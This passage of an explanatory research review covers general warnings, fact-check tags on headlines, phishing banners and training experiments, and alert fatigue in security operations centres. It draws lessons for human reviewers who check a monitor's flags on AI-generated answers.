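Most people already know that generative AI can make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that it makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, also asked people to mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. About 1.5 people liked the standard reminder that "AI can make mistakes" for each one who disliked it, compared with 4 for "Verify the results". These are opinions about wording, and the researchers did not measure whether the preferred phrase led to more checking. It may be relevant that Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, the one general warning here that changed behaviour, was also an instruction to verify.

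Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about their own habits, 75% said they check the AI's output at least some of the time. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing it with other sources, often through a search engine. Observed behaviour looks less careful, since Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an AI search engine in which participants rarely clicked on the links to its sources. About 11% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. People who check only then will catch obvious errors but miss plausible ones, for which a flag would be most useful.

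Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which such studies often merge. A warning can make people more sceptical without getting them to check the answer or rely on it less. They describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-written false claims. Most of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured only reliance, so when a warning fails, it is usually unclear whether people never became suspicious or became suspicious and found nothing.

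Some of the people surveyed asked for more specific guidance than a general warning. They wanted to know how often AI is wrong, how to check it quickly, and, in one person's words, "What categories are more reliable?" Researchers can't yet say how much answering that question would help. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people examine the same AI's answers in a risky category and a safe one.

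## General warnings and fact-check tags on news headlines

Facebook has tried both flags and general warnings on false news. In December 2016 it began putting a "Disputed" tag on stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and in April 2017 it put tips for spotting false news at the top of people's feeds. Unlike most flags on AI output, a fact-check tag appears only after a person has investigated the story.

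Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared general warnings with fact-check tags in May 2017. They recruited 2,994 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. A control group of 433 saw no headlines. The other 2,561 saw nine political headlines in Facebook's format. Three were true, three were false and favoured Donald Trump, and three were false and attacked him.

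About half of these people first read a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips, while the rest read harmless instructions. Separately, the researchers showed a third of all participants no tags, a third the tag "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" on four of the six false headlines, and a third the tag "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" on four. People rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). For each of the three treatments, the table gives the change in average rating among people who saw only that treatment, compared with people who saw none. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

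| | Tagged false headlines | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | – | −0.08* | −0.12* |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24* | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34* | +0.04 | +0.03 |

Without a warning or tag, people rated 29% of the false headlines as somewhat or very accurate. A "Disputed" tag reduced that to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag reduced it to 16%. "Rated false" worked significantly better, perhaps because "Disputed" leaves open who is right. The general warning reduced belief in false headlines much less than the tags did, and it also reduced belief in true ones. Combining it with the tags didn't make them more effective.

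The general warning seems to have lowered ratings of true headlines only among people who saw no tags. Among those who also saw "Rated false" tags, the estimates imply that the warning changed these ratings by only +0.02. The tags may have focused people's suspicion on the tagged headlines, but this difference between the groups is one interaction among several and could be due to chance.

### A higher threshold for belief

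A general warning gives a reader no information about any particular headline. Suppose the reader believes headlines that seem plausible enough to pass some threshold. The warning raises that threshold, so the reader rejects more false headlines but also more true ones. In signal detection terms, the warning shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. A correct tag adds information about a particular headline, so it can widen the gap between how plausible true and false headlines seem.

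The harm from a higher threshold for believing headlines depends on the share of headlines that are false. If the plausibility of true and false headlines follows two bell curves of equal width, a reader who believes 82% of true headlines and 29% of false ones would believe about 79% and 26% after raising the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation. Among 1,000 headlines of which 10 are false, that reader would believe 0.3 fewer false headlines and 27 fewer true ones. Two-thirds of the headlines in the experiment were false, but Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, cite estimates that misinformation makes up less than 1% of what people see.

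Clayton and colleagues did not fit a signal detection model, so the threshold account is an interpretation of their averages. It fits them well, since the warning lowered ratings of true and false headlines by amounts the researchers could not tell apart. They suggest two explanations, either of which would raise the threshold. The warning may simply have made people think about deception, or it may have produced a *tainted truth* effect, in which eyewitnesses warned about misinformation overcorrect and recognise fewer true details.

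Other research on warnings and training has had mixed results. Hameleers and van der Meer describe work by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that games meant to train players against misinformation lowered their belief in false headlines without improving their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. They also describe an experiment by Guess and colleagues in which a short warning improved that ability in both India and the United States. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* cites a study by Roozenbeek and colleagues in which videos about the hallmarks of misinformation helped people tell accurate content from inaccurate. A message that teaches people what to look for can plausibly do more than raise the threshold for belief, if the signs are visible. Clayton and colleagues removed news outlets' names from their headlines, so readers had little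 to examine, as did the people who estimated the contents of jars in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all made people more sceptical of both true and false information.

### Warnings about one topic

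Hameleers and van der Meer tested whether a narrower warning avoids this problem. They showed 1,105 Americans a message about false news in general, a category warning about false news on the war in Ukraine, or an unrelated story about a Rembrandt painting. Some versions of the two false-news messages stressed the threat of misinformation, and others pointed out that most news can be trusted. People then marked 16 headlines as true, false or "don't know". Eight headlines were about the war and eight were about other topics, and half of each group were true.

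None of the messages changed belief in true or false headlines, and the Ukraine warning worked no better on headlines about Ukraine. The task may have been too hard for a warning to help. Depending on the headline, between 21% and 54% of people answered "don't know", and someone who has never heard of an event can't judge a headline about it any better after reading that some reports are false.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers let the warnings' effects vary with people's trust in the media. For someone with a trust score of zero, the Ukraine warning lowered belief in false headlines by an estimated 1.27 points, and the general warning lowered belief in true ones by 1.26, on scales from −8 to 8. For someone with the average trust score of 3.6, the same estimates imply a drop of only about 0.2 points in each case. This is weak support for the researchers' suggestion to tailor warnings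 to people's trust in the media.

### What a missing tag implies

Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so most false stories will carry no tag. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argued that readers may take a missing tag to mean that someone checked the story and found it true. This resembles relying on a silent alarm, except that the reader must also guess whether anyone checked the story at all.

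Their model uses Bayes' rule. Let *p* be a reader's belief that a headline is true before looking for a tag, and *c* the chance, in the reader's view, that fact-checkers have examined it. In the simplest case, fact-checkers make no mistakes and tag every false headline they examine, so that

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no tag}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

This is larger than *p* whenever the reader is unsure about the headline and *c* is above zero. A reader who starts at 50% and sees no tag should move to 67% if they think half of all headlines get checked, but only to 51% if they think 5% do. If fact-checkers also tag headlines they find to be true, a missing tag means only that nobody has checked the headline, and belief should stay at *p*. Pennycook and colleagues' full model allows for mistakes by fact-checkers and has the same implications.

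They tested the idea on 5,271 Mechanical Turk workers in the summer of 2017. Everyone rated 12 true and 12 false headlines, and one group saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tags lowered ratings of the headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised ratings of untagged headlines, both true and false, by 0.011. Both effects are small, but the increase was about a third the size of the decrease. When the researchers asked some of the people who had seen tags, 21.5% said they thought untagged headlines had been checked and verified.

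In a second experiment, in 2019, researchers asked 1,568 people which of 32 headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. The researchers told everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines and explained what the tags meant. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another saw those stamps and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The cells give the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

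| | False, stamped | False, unstamped | True, unstamped | True, stamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8 | 40.9 | – |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1 | 36.2 | 44.5 | – |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 46.0 |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The share of people who thought that unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38% to 16%, which supports the proposed explanation. However, the "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

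In this experiment, people were right to infer that unstamped headlines were more likely to be true, which is the inference behind the implied truth effect. With only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The same inference also led people to trust the four false unstamped headlines more.

Pennycook and colleagues warn that tags could increase average belief in false news if fewer than about a third of false headlines carry one. They assume that tags raise belief in untagged headlines by the same amount even as tags become rarer, but acknowledge that this effect may shrink if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. In the simple model above, readers who know how much gets checked are never worse off on average. If 5% of headlines are checked and readers know it, their average belief in false headlines falls from 50% to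 49%. If they think that half are checked, it rises to 63%. The danger therefore comes mostly from readers overestimating how much has been checked.

### Later tests

Several later studies report no such spillover, but most of them could easily have missed it. For untagged false headlines, Clayton and colleagues estimated effects of 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale, which were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These estimates are about as large as the effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, which was 0.03 on the same scale.

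In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Two-thirds of the participants saw four of the six false posts with a corrective comment from another user. The comments had no significant effect on belief in the uncorrected posts, true or false. But they lowered belief even in the corrected posts by at most 0.16 points on a four-point scale, so a spillover a third as large would have been hard to detect. People also have little reason to think that a post without a critical comment has passed a check.

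Studies have had mixed results on whether labelling AI-made content changes how people judge unlabelled content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines (estimate 0.04, margin of error −0.04 to 0.11). Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, did find an effect in a preregistered experiment with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw six real photographs and six images made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered people's belief that the events in those images had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and raised it for unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI images also made people more receptive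 to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

The implied truth effect is probably real but small, a fifth to a third the size of the tags' effect on tagged headlines. It may be close to zero where nothing suggests that anyone is checking headlines systematically.

### Readers who distrust the fact-checkers

Warnings on false headlines influence even people who distrust fact-checkers, though less strongly. Martel and Rand tested such warnings in 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). One group saw warnings on most of the false headlines and the other saw none. The warnings reduced belief in the labelled headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%, which were still significant.

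The researchers offer several explanations. Some people may express distrust of fact-checkers mainly out of loyalty to their party. Others may trust fact-checkers' competence but suspect them of choosing targets unfairly. A warning may also prompt people to look at the headline again and notice that it is implausible, in which case the flag can work even if they don't trust its source. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

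Giving a reason also seems to help. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated the trustworthiness of notes that explained why a post was misleading at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for expert flags that gave no reason.

Tags may change behavior on a real platform less than people's stated intentions suggest. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites an analysis of Twitter by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, who found that warning labels made no overall difference to how people interacted with posts, although well-explained labels could reduce interaction.

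### From readers to paid reviewers

Clayton and colleagues treated looking things up as a threat to the validity of their experiment and asked participants to admit if they had done it. Looking things up is a reviewer's job, so a higher threshold for believing a claim has different consequences for reviewers. A reader who doubts a true headline ends up believing less that is true, while a reviewer who doubts a good answer can check it and lose only some time. Checking also lets the reviewer tell good answers from bad ones, which a general warning doesn't do. But suspicion of every answer still doesn't help the pharmacy's staff choose which 200 to open.

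The implied truth effect seems more likely to carry over, because reviewers also have to guess what a missing flag means, as radiologists do with unmarked lesions on scans. If the pharmacy's better monitor screens every answer, about 0.02% of the unflagged ones are bad. If it screens only 1,000 answers chosen at random, 0.09% of the unflagged ones are bad, close to the 0.1% among all answers. In the second case, a reviewer who thinks the monitor screened everything would underestimate the risk of an unflagged answer by a factor of more than four. The pharmacy can prevent this mistake by marking the answers the monitor has not screened.

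Marking answers that the monitor has passed is riskier. The experiment's "TRUE" stamps never appeared on a false headline, but the monitor would pass two bad answers a day, and the mark might make reviewers trust those answers more.

The tags' strong effect on belief is a poor guide to how reviewers will treat flags, because every tag in these headline experiments was correct. Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found in three experiments with 1,313 people that readers also followed mistaken labels. They attribute this to people's experience of mostly correct labels in the media. The pharmacy's staff would have the opposite experience, because nearly all the flags they check are false alarms.

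## Warning banners and staff training against phishing email

The headline experiments were online surveys, so participants knew researchers were studying their answers. Employers have run longer tests of flags and instruction against *phishing*, on staff doing their ordinary work. In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email that seems to come from a trustworthy sender, hoping the recipient will enter a password on a fake website or open a harmful file. Many companies send their staff harmless imitations and record who falls for them.

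A warning banner at the top of a suspicious email is a flag. Staff training is closer to a general warning, because it describes the threat and leaves employees to spot it in their inboxes. It usually also lists telltale signs, so it is partly a category warning.

For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent each of 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Five linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. The company recorded clicks and *dangerous actions*, such as entering a password on the website or letting the attached document run code. Employees knew that their employer sometimes ran such tests, but not that a study was under way.

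The company randomly divided the employees into 12 groups. Four groups saw no banner on the simulated attacks, four saw a short banner saying that the email looked suspicious, and four saw a detailed banner that also gave reasons, such as a link whose text did not match its destination. In each banner condition, half of the employees were sent to a training page if they took a dangerous action. The groups also differed in the feedback employees got when they reported an email.

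| Banner | Clicks | Share of emails | Dangerous actions | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 | 2.3% |

The groups were almost equal in size, so each row covers about 39,300 emails. The short banner reduced dangerous actions by two-thirds and the detailed one by 70%. Some people still gave away a password despite a banner telling them to be careful. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, a 2018 study, also reports that security cues reduced but did not eliminate risky actions in a real-world phishing test.

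### Whether reasons help

The detailed banner did slightly better than the other banner on both measures, with about 10% fewer dangerous actions. The difference was not statistically significant, though a small benefit is possible. Most of the effect came from having a banner at all.

Other research has found a larger benefit from giving reasons. *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Greco and colleagues in which explanations reduced the share of phishing warnings that people clicked past from 20.8% to 11.8%. Those warnings appeared after people clicked a link and made them choose between going back and continuing. A banner above an email doesn't interrupt anyone, so employees can obey it or overlook it without reading the reasons. The participants in Greco and colleagues' experiment were also playing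 a fictional office worker, and may have been more willing to read than people with a full inbox.

Reasons may be more useful to a reviewer than to these employees. People can follow flags that are always correct without understanding the reasons for them, but someone who has to work out which flags are false needs to know what triggered each one. No one in Lain and colleagues' experiment had to identify false flags.

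### Banners that were never wrong

In the banner groups, every simulated attack had a banner. The company did not add these banners to genuine emails, even those that its filter considered suspicious but let through. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some employees may have learned to treat a banner as a sure sign of an attack, or even of a training exercise. The experiment tested only flags that were always right, so it can't show how people would respond to false alarms.

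False alarms are hard to avoid with this kind of flag because email filters block messages they confidently classify as phishing and put banners on doubtful ones, some of which will be harmless. _Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!_ (2024) describes wrongly marked legitimate emails as about as common as suspicious emails that slip through, but gives no rate. Employees in the experiment saw only eight of the study's banners in 15 months, far too few to cause the alert fatigue that security staff can develop.

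Cau and colleagues did include a false alarm. They had 750 people try out an email program containing 14 messages, and attached warnings to the two phishing messages and one genuine message. When the warnings came with explanations that Llama 3.3, a language model, had written from features of the email, people clicked past 14.6% of those on phishing and 14.4% of those on the genuine message. With explanations by human experts, they clicked past 9.8% of the false warnings. Most people therefore obeyed the false alarm even when told what looked suspicious, much as Horne and Nevo's readers followed mistaken labels. However, nobody saw more than three warnings, and participants lost nothing by abandoning a genuine email. An employee who keeps losing real invoices would have more reason to ignore the warnings.

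The experiment by Lain and colleagues also did not measure how people respond to missed attacks, because the banner groups never received a simulated attack without a banner. If a filter put banners on half of all attacks, and people were no more careless with the rest, dangerous actions would fall from 7.6% to about 5.1% of attack emails. The improvement would be smaller if people trusted emails more because they had no banner (an implied truth effect).

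The paper does contain figures on people's false alarms. Employees could press a button to report suspicious emails, and 68% of their reports were correct, but most of these concerned the simulated attacks. Of the 7,191 other emails they reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18% were malicious. The company could tolerate this low precision because a second, slower filter sorted the reports and left only about 1.5 a day for a person to examine. Reports also came quickly, with about a tenth arriving within five minutes of the email.

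Lain and colleagues found that employees who were thanked for correct reports went on to report more. The comparison isn't fully random, however, because everyone in the positive-feedback group had correctly reported at least one malicious or simulated email, while the comparison group included some people who had reported only legitimate ones.

### A training page that backfired

The training page, which employees could skip, told them that they had failed a test, pointed out the signs they had missed and offered tips, a video and quizzes. Companies call this *embedded training*, and it is based on the idea that people learn best right after a mistake.

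Employees who could receive the page performed 2,730 dangerous actions (4.6% of emails), compared with 2,155 (3.7%) among those who could not. The page appeared only after a dangerous action, so it could affect only later actions. The two halves had about the same number of people who fell for no attack or just one, and the difference came from those who fell for more than one.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited gave complete answers, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

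The same experiment therefore found that flags helped a lot and instruction did harm. But the comparison favours the flags, because they were always right and appeared before the mistake. The instruction page appeared afterwards and had to influence a decision that might be months away.

### Four kinds of training in a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested whether better training pages would work. They sent each of more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, which runs hospitals and clinics, one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. They used ten different emails, or *lures*, and counted a click on the link as a failure.

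A control group saw an ordinary error page after clicking. The other four groups saw either a page of advice or an exercise with questions, and each of these was either general or adapted to the email that had fooled the person. These are the failure rates, averaged across the ten lures:

| What people saw after clicking | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Error page | 13.8% |
| General advice | 12.2% |
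| General exercise | 11.9% |
| Advice about that email | 12.0% |
| Exercise about that email | 12.1% |

Training lowered the failure rate by a statistically significant 1.7 percentage points on average, but the choice of lure mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had failed at least once.

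The 1.7-point difference probably understates how much the pages helped the people who saw them. Only about a tenth of employees clicked in a typical month, so the trained groups always included many people who had never seen any training. But that is a weakness of the method itself, since people see the lesson only after making a mistake.

Even people who reached a training page mostly ignored it. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and 37% to 51%, depending on the page, had a recorded time of zero. Some of the zeros may come from browsers that blocked the timer. People formally completed the training in only 24% of visits.

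In the groups given exercises, people who completed one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who did not. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence that the exercise itself helped. They argue that if conscientious people simply finish more training, people who finished a page of advice should also have failed less often, but they did not. However, finishing an exercise required answering every question, while finishing the advice took one click at the bottom of a page, so the exercise may have singled out more conscientious people. The random comparison in the table is safer evidence, and it found that the exercises did no better than the advice.

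All employees also had to take a yearly general security course, much of it about phishing. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between the time since a person last completed the course and the chance of failing a phishing test. The small estimated trend was toward fewer failures among people who had taken the course longer ago. Because the study had no untrained group, this result could mean either that the course didn't help or that its benefit never faded. A lasting benefit seems unlikely, since gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months in earlier studies.

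### Reminders without lessons

A training page teaches people about phishing and also reminds them that it exists. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate these effects in a study of 4,554 employees who received three simulated attacks over six weeks. Some saw a training page when they entered their login details. Others received an email the next morning saying they had failed a test and would have to take a course if they failed again. The email, also sent to their manager, did not explain how to recognise phishing.

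The table covers only people who failed at least one test, and shows how many of them failed twice or three times in total.

| After a failure | People | Failed twice | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The page and the email each significantly reduced repeat failures, with no significant difference between them, but the email led to fewer clicks. Adding the page to the email brought no clear benefit. Lain and colleagues conclude that such training works mainly by reminding people of the threat.

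The counts behind this are small. Ten people in the untreated group failed all three tests, compared with one or two in each of the other groups. The warning email was both a threat and a reminder, and the study can't separate their effects. The conclusion does fit what employees said in 25 interviews. Almost all who remembered the training page had not read it through, often for lack of time, and those who had read it felt they already knew the rules. "That's just my way of working," explained one employee who had visited the link in all three attacks.

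The result may also explain why training helped a little in this study but backfired in the 2021 experiment. Attacks were at least two weeks apart in this study, but about two months apart on average in the 2021 experiment. A reminder that lasts a few weeks would have worn off before most of the attacks in that experiment.

### The case for lasting gains

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, argue that training can have lasting effects if people have to complete it. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with a common owner throughout 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated attack had to finish a short course before returning to normal work. The monthly failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

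The study had no untrained control group, so something else could have caused the drop. The lures changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%. In Ho and colleagues' data, changing the lure could alter the failure rate by a factor of 17 without any training. Holidays and new staff also affected the monthly figures.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the employees who failed once never failed again, and credit the immediate feedback. But in the 2021 experiment by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked again, even though the training page there made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Most people who fall for an occasional attack won't fall for another within a year, whatever their employer does. The decline may still be partly real, and mandatory training for everyone who fails deserves a test with a control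 group.

Without a control group, an organisation's records can support opposite conclusions about training, depending on the statistical method. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated attacks on 19,341 university employees, all of whom saw a training page if they clicked. One standard method implied that a click and its training page made the next click 8.8 percentage points less likely, and another implied 11.6 points more likely. The researchers reject the first estimate as a known statistical artefact, and the second because it does not separate the effect of clicking from some people's consistently greater tendency to click. They estimate an increase of between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

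They also found that the increase nearly vanished after pages that appealed to emotions or simple rules of thumb and urged people to report suspicious emails. There were 17 pages, each tied to a particular attack, so it is hard to know whether their design was responsible. The increase was larger when the next email used the same kind of persuasion, which is discouraging because the pages were meant to teach people about the trick that had just fooled them.

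### Which of these problems reviewers would share

Most employees barely looked at the training. Professional reviewers have a better reason to read their instructions, because finding faults is their job, and an employer can set aside time for the reading. Making training mandatory probably isn't enough by itself, though. The hospital's annual course was mandatory and had no measurable effect, and in Lain and colleagues' later study, mandatory training did not significantly help people who had already failed twice. The lessons on blurred traffic lights in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment worked better, but they included practice with feedback, and people used them immediately.

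Reviewers who apply the same rules every day should also be less likely to forget them than office workers, who may go months without knowingly meeting a phishing email and so get little practice. But reviewers could still become less alert, since people can remember a rule well and stop expecting to need it. This could easily happen to the pharmacy's random checker, who finds one bad answer every five days.

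The most important difference is that employees read email to do something else. Many of those interviewed knew the signs of phishing but were not thinking about them when the message arrived. A banner can remind them of the danger at that moment, which training months earlier can't reliably do. Dedicated reviewers are already looking for faults, so they should need this reminder less than employees do, but they still need flags to help them choose which answers to open. Someone who approves an AI's work while busy with another task is in much the same position as the employees.

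If training works mainly by reminding people, the pharmacy could slip a few known bad answers into the pile each week and tell staff promptly when they miss one. This would use some of the 200 daily checks, but it would also measure how many faults staff miss in the answers they open, which neither flags nor general warnings can do.

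## Alerts in security operations centres

A *security operations centre* is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock. Monitoring software sends the team a steady stream of alerts, and checking them is its main job. The office workers in the phishing experiments, by contrast, saw a warning banner every couple of months, while busy with something else. Nearly all of the team's alerts need no action, as one would expect from Axelsson's arithmetic, so these teams already work under the conditions that the pharmacy's reviewers would face.

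### From detector to escalation

A detector compares network activity with a set of rules. One rule might raise an alert when a computer contacts 250 others within five seconds, because malicious software often does this to find computers to infect, and people using a computer normally don't. The alert goes to a central program that collects alerts and activity logs from many sources and can combine related ones.

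In many centres, a first-line analyst, known as tier 1, makes a quick initial check of alerts, according to *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019). These analysts are typically junior, according to *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), and they check whether the alert is relevant to their organisation, whether the same computer has set off other alerts, what that computer normally does, and whether an attack has left any evidence.

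If the computer turns out to be a scanner that the IT department uses to find weaknesses, the analyst closes the alert. If the analyst can't rule out an attack, they pass the alert and the evidence to tier 2. A tier 2 analyst works out which systems are affected and may block traffic or disable an account. The hardest cases go to a third tier.

How well analysts first check an alert depends largely on unwritten habits. Kersten and colleagues worked with senior staff at a commercial centre to turn the four kinds of information into a fixed sequence of steps, then gave ten of the centre's first-line analysts 80 alerts each. Analysts who followed the steps were 2.5 times more likely to judge an alert correctly. This presumably refers to odds, because otherwise the other analysts would have been right at most 40% of the time on a choice between two answers. The centre's tier 2 analyst helped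 design the steps and also set the correct answers, so some of the gain may only reflect agreement with that person. Still, the steps are general instructions that explain how to check any alert, which ordinary warnings about AI rarely do for AI outputs.

### What 115 million alerts were about

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Its nine staff look after a network with more than 17,000 active users. Between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020, one monitoring tool there produced 115.6 million alerts.

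The centre averaged about 135,000 alerts a day before the gap and 25,000 after it, when the staff had better rules and a router that automatically blocked some of the sources. The router dealt with 45% of the later alerts, which still left about 13,800 a day, or more than 1,500 for each member of the team.

The researchers worked with the centre's analysts to find the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from the later period, December 2020 to July 2022:

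| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt at an attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Security staff call a match a *benign trigger* when the rule worked as intended but the activity was harmless. About 2.7 million of these alerts came from outside firms testing the network's defences with the centre's agreement. Another 2.6 million reported failures in the logging system that were unrelated to attacks. The unknown alerts may include more benign triggers, and possibly attacks that nobody noticed.

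The 1,114 alerts in the top row came from only three attacks. One set off 1,101 alerts, another set off 12, and the third set off one.

The monitor's precision depends on which alerts count as correct, so an analyst and a vendor could describe the same alerts very differently and both be accurate. If only successful attacks count, precision is 0.008%, far below 10%, the lowest precision in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. If failed attempts count too, it is 27%. If an alert counts as correct whenever its rule matched what it was meant to match, precision is at least 76%.

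In the attack with 1,101 alerts, an intruder got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021 through an account with no password. No alert sounded until two minutes later, when the server contacted 250 outside computers within five seconds. More than a thousand other alerts about the same server followed, whereas the average computer on this network sets off 0.14 alerts in four hours. An analyst recognised the problem at 7:11 a.m. and cut the server off.

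Yang and colleagues don't explain the delay of almost three and a half hours. The centre operates day and night but has fewer people at night, and its staff discover most attacks during office hours. The attack also accounted for only 6% of the tool's 17,839 alerts that day. Anyone reading the alerts one at a time would have had many others to get through, but a list sorted by computer would probably have put this server near the top.

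The researchers found that all three attacks stood out because each involved an unusual combination of alert types on one machine. Three attacks are too few to test a method, but the idea would take little effort to try on AI outputs, for instance by grouping the pharmacy's flagged answers by conversation and starting with the conversations that have the most unusual mix of flags.

### Accurate alerts that nobody needs

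Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and then interviewed 21 at seven centres, most of them British. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often reported a security event where there was none, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, from impression rather than a count, that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team had to look at them anyway. Of two survey respondents who gave figures for their own work, one found one real threat in every 100 alerts and the other found 50 in every 200.

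When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, most of the 99% turned out to be benign triggers. One interviewee described a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. The rule works perfectly, but many companies run outdated Java, and some knowingly keep it because older systems depend on it. The same interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Because "drop table" is also a database command for deleting data, every sale set off an alarm about a database attack. This was a false alarm in the strict sense, since nothing relevant to security had happened.

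The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better rule could tell furniture from database commands, but no improvement to the Java rule would help, because its alerts are already accurate and the detector lacks only the information that the company has accepted the risk. Analysts learn such context slowly and by accident. One team investigated a surge of unfamiliar traffic before learning that the network team, who sat next to them, had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

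Monitors of AI outputs will have benign triggers too. If the pharmacy's monitor flagged every answer that mentioned a dose above the limit on the packet, it could identify those doses correctly every time and still waste the reviewers' time on customers whose doctors had prescribed the higher dose.

Alahmadi and colleagues propose five properties of a useful alarm:

- **Reliable.** It looks for a specific threat, using signs that don't change from week to week, and it takes account of analysts' feedback on earlier mistakes.
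- **Explainable.** It shows why it went off.
- **Analytical.** It lets analysts pursue their own questions about the event.
- **Contextual.** It includes facts about the organisation, such as its working hours or the purpose of the computer concerned.
- **Transferable.** People can adapt it to the organisation that uses it.

The five properties come from interviews, and the study didn't test whether alarms that have them lead to better decisions. The complaints behind them are fairly specific, though. One analyst said he couldn't respect an alarm if its maker wouldn't reveal what had set it off. Interviewees respected alarms more when they had designed them for the organisation they were watching, presumably because they already knew the reasons and the context.

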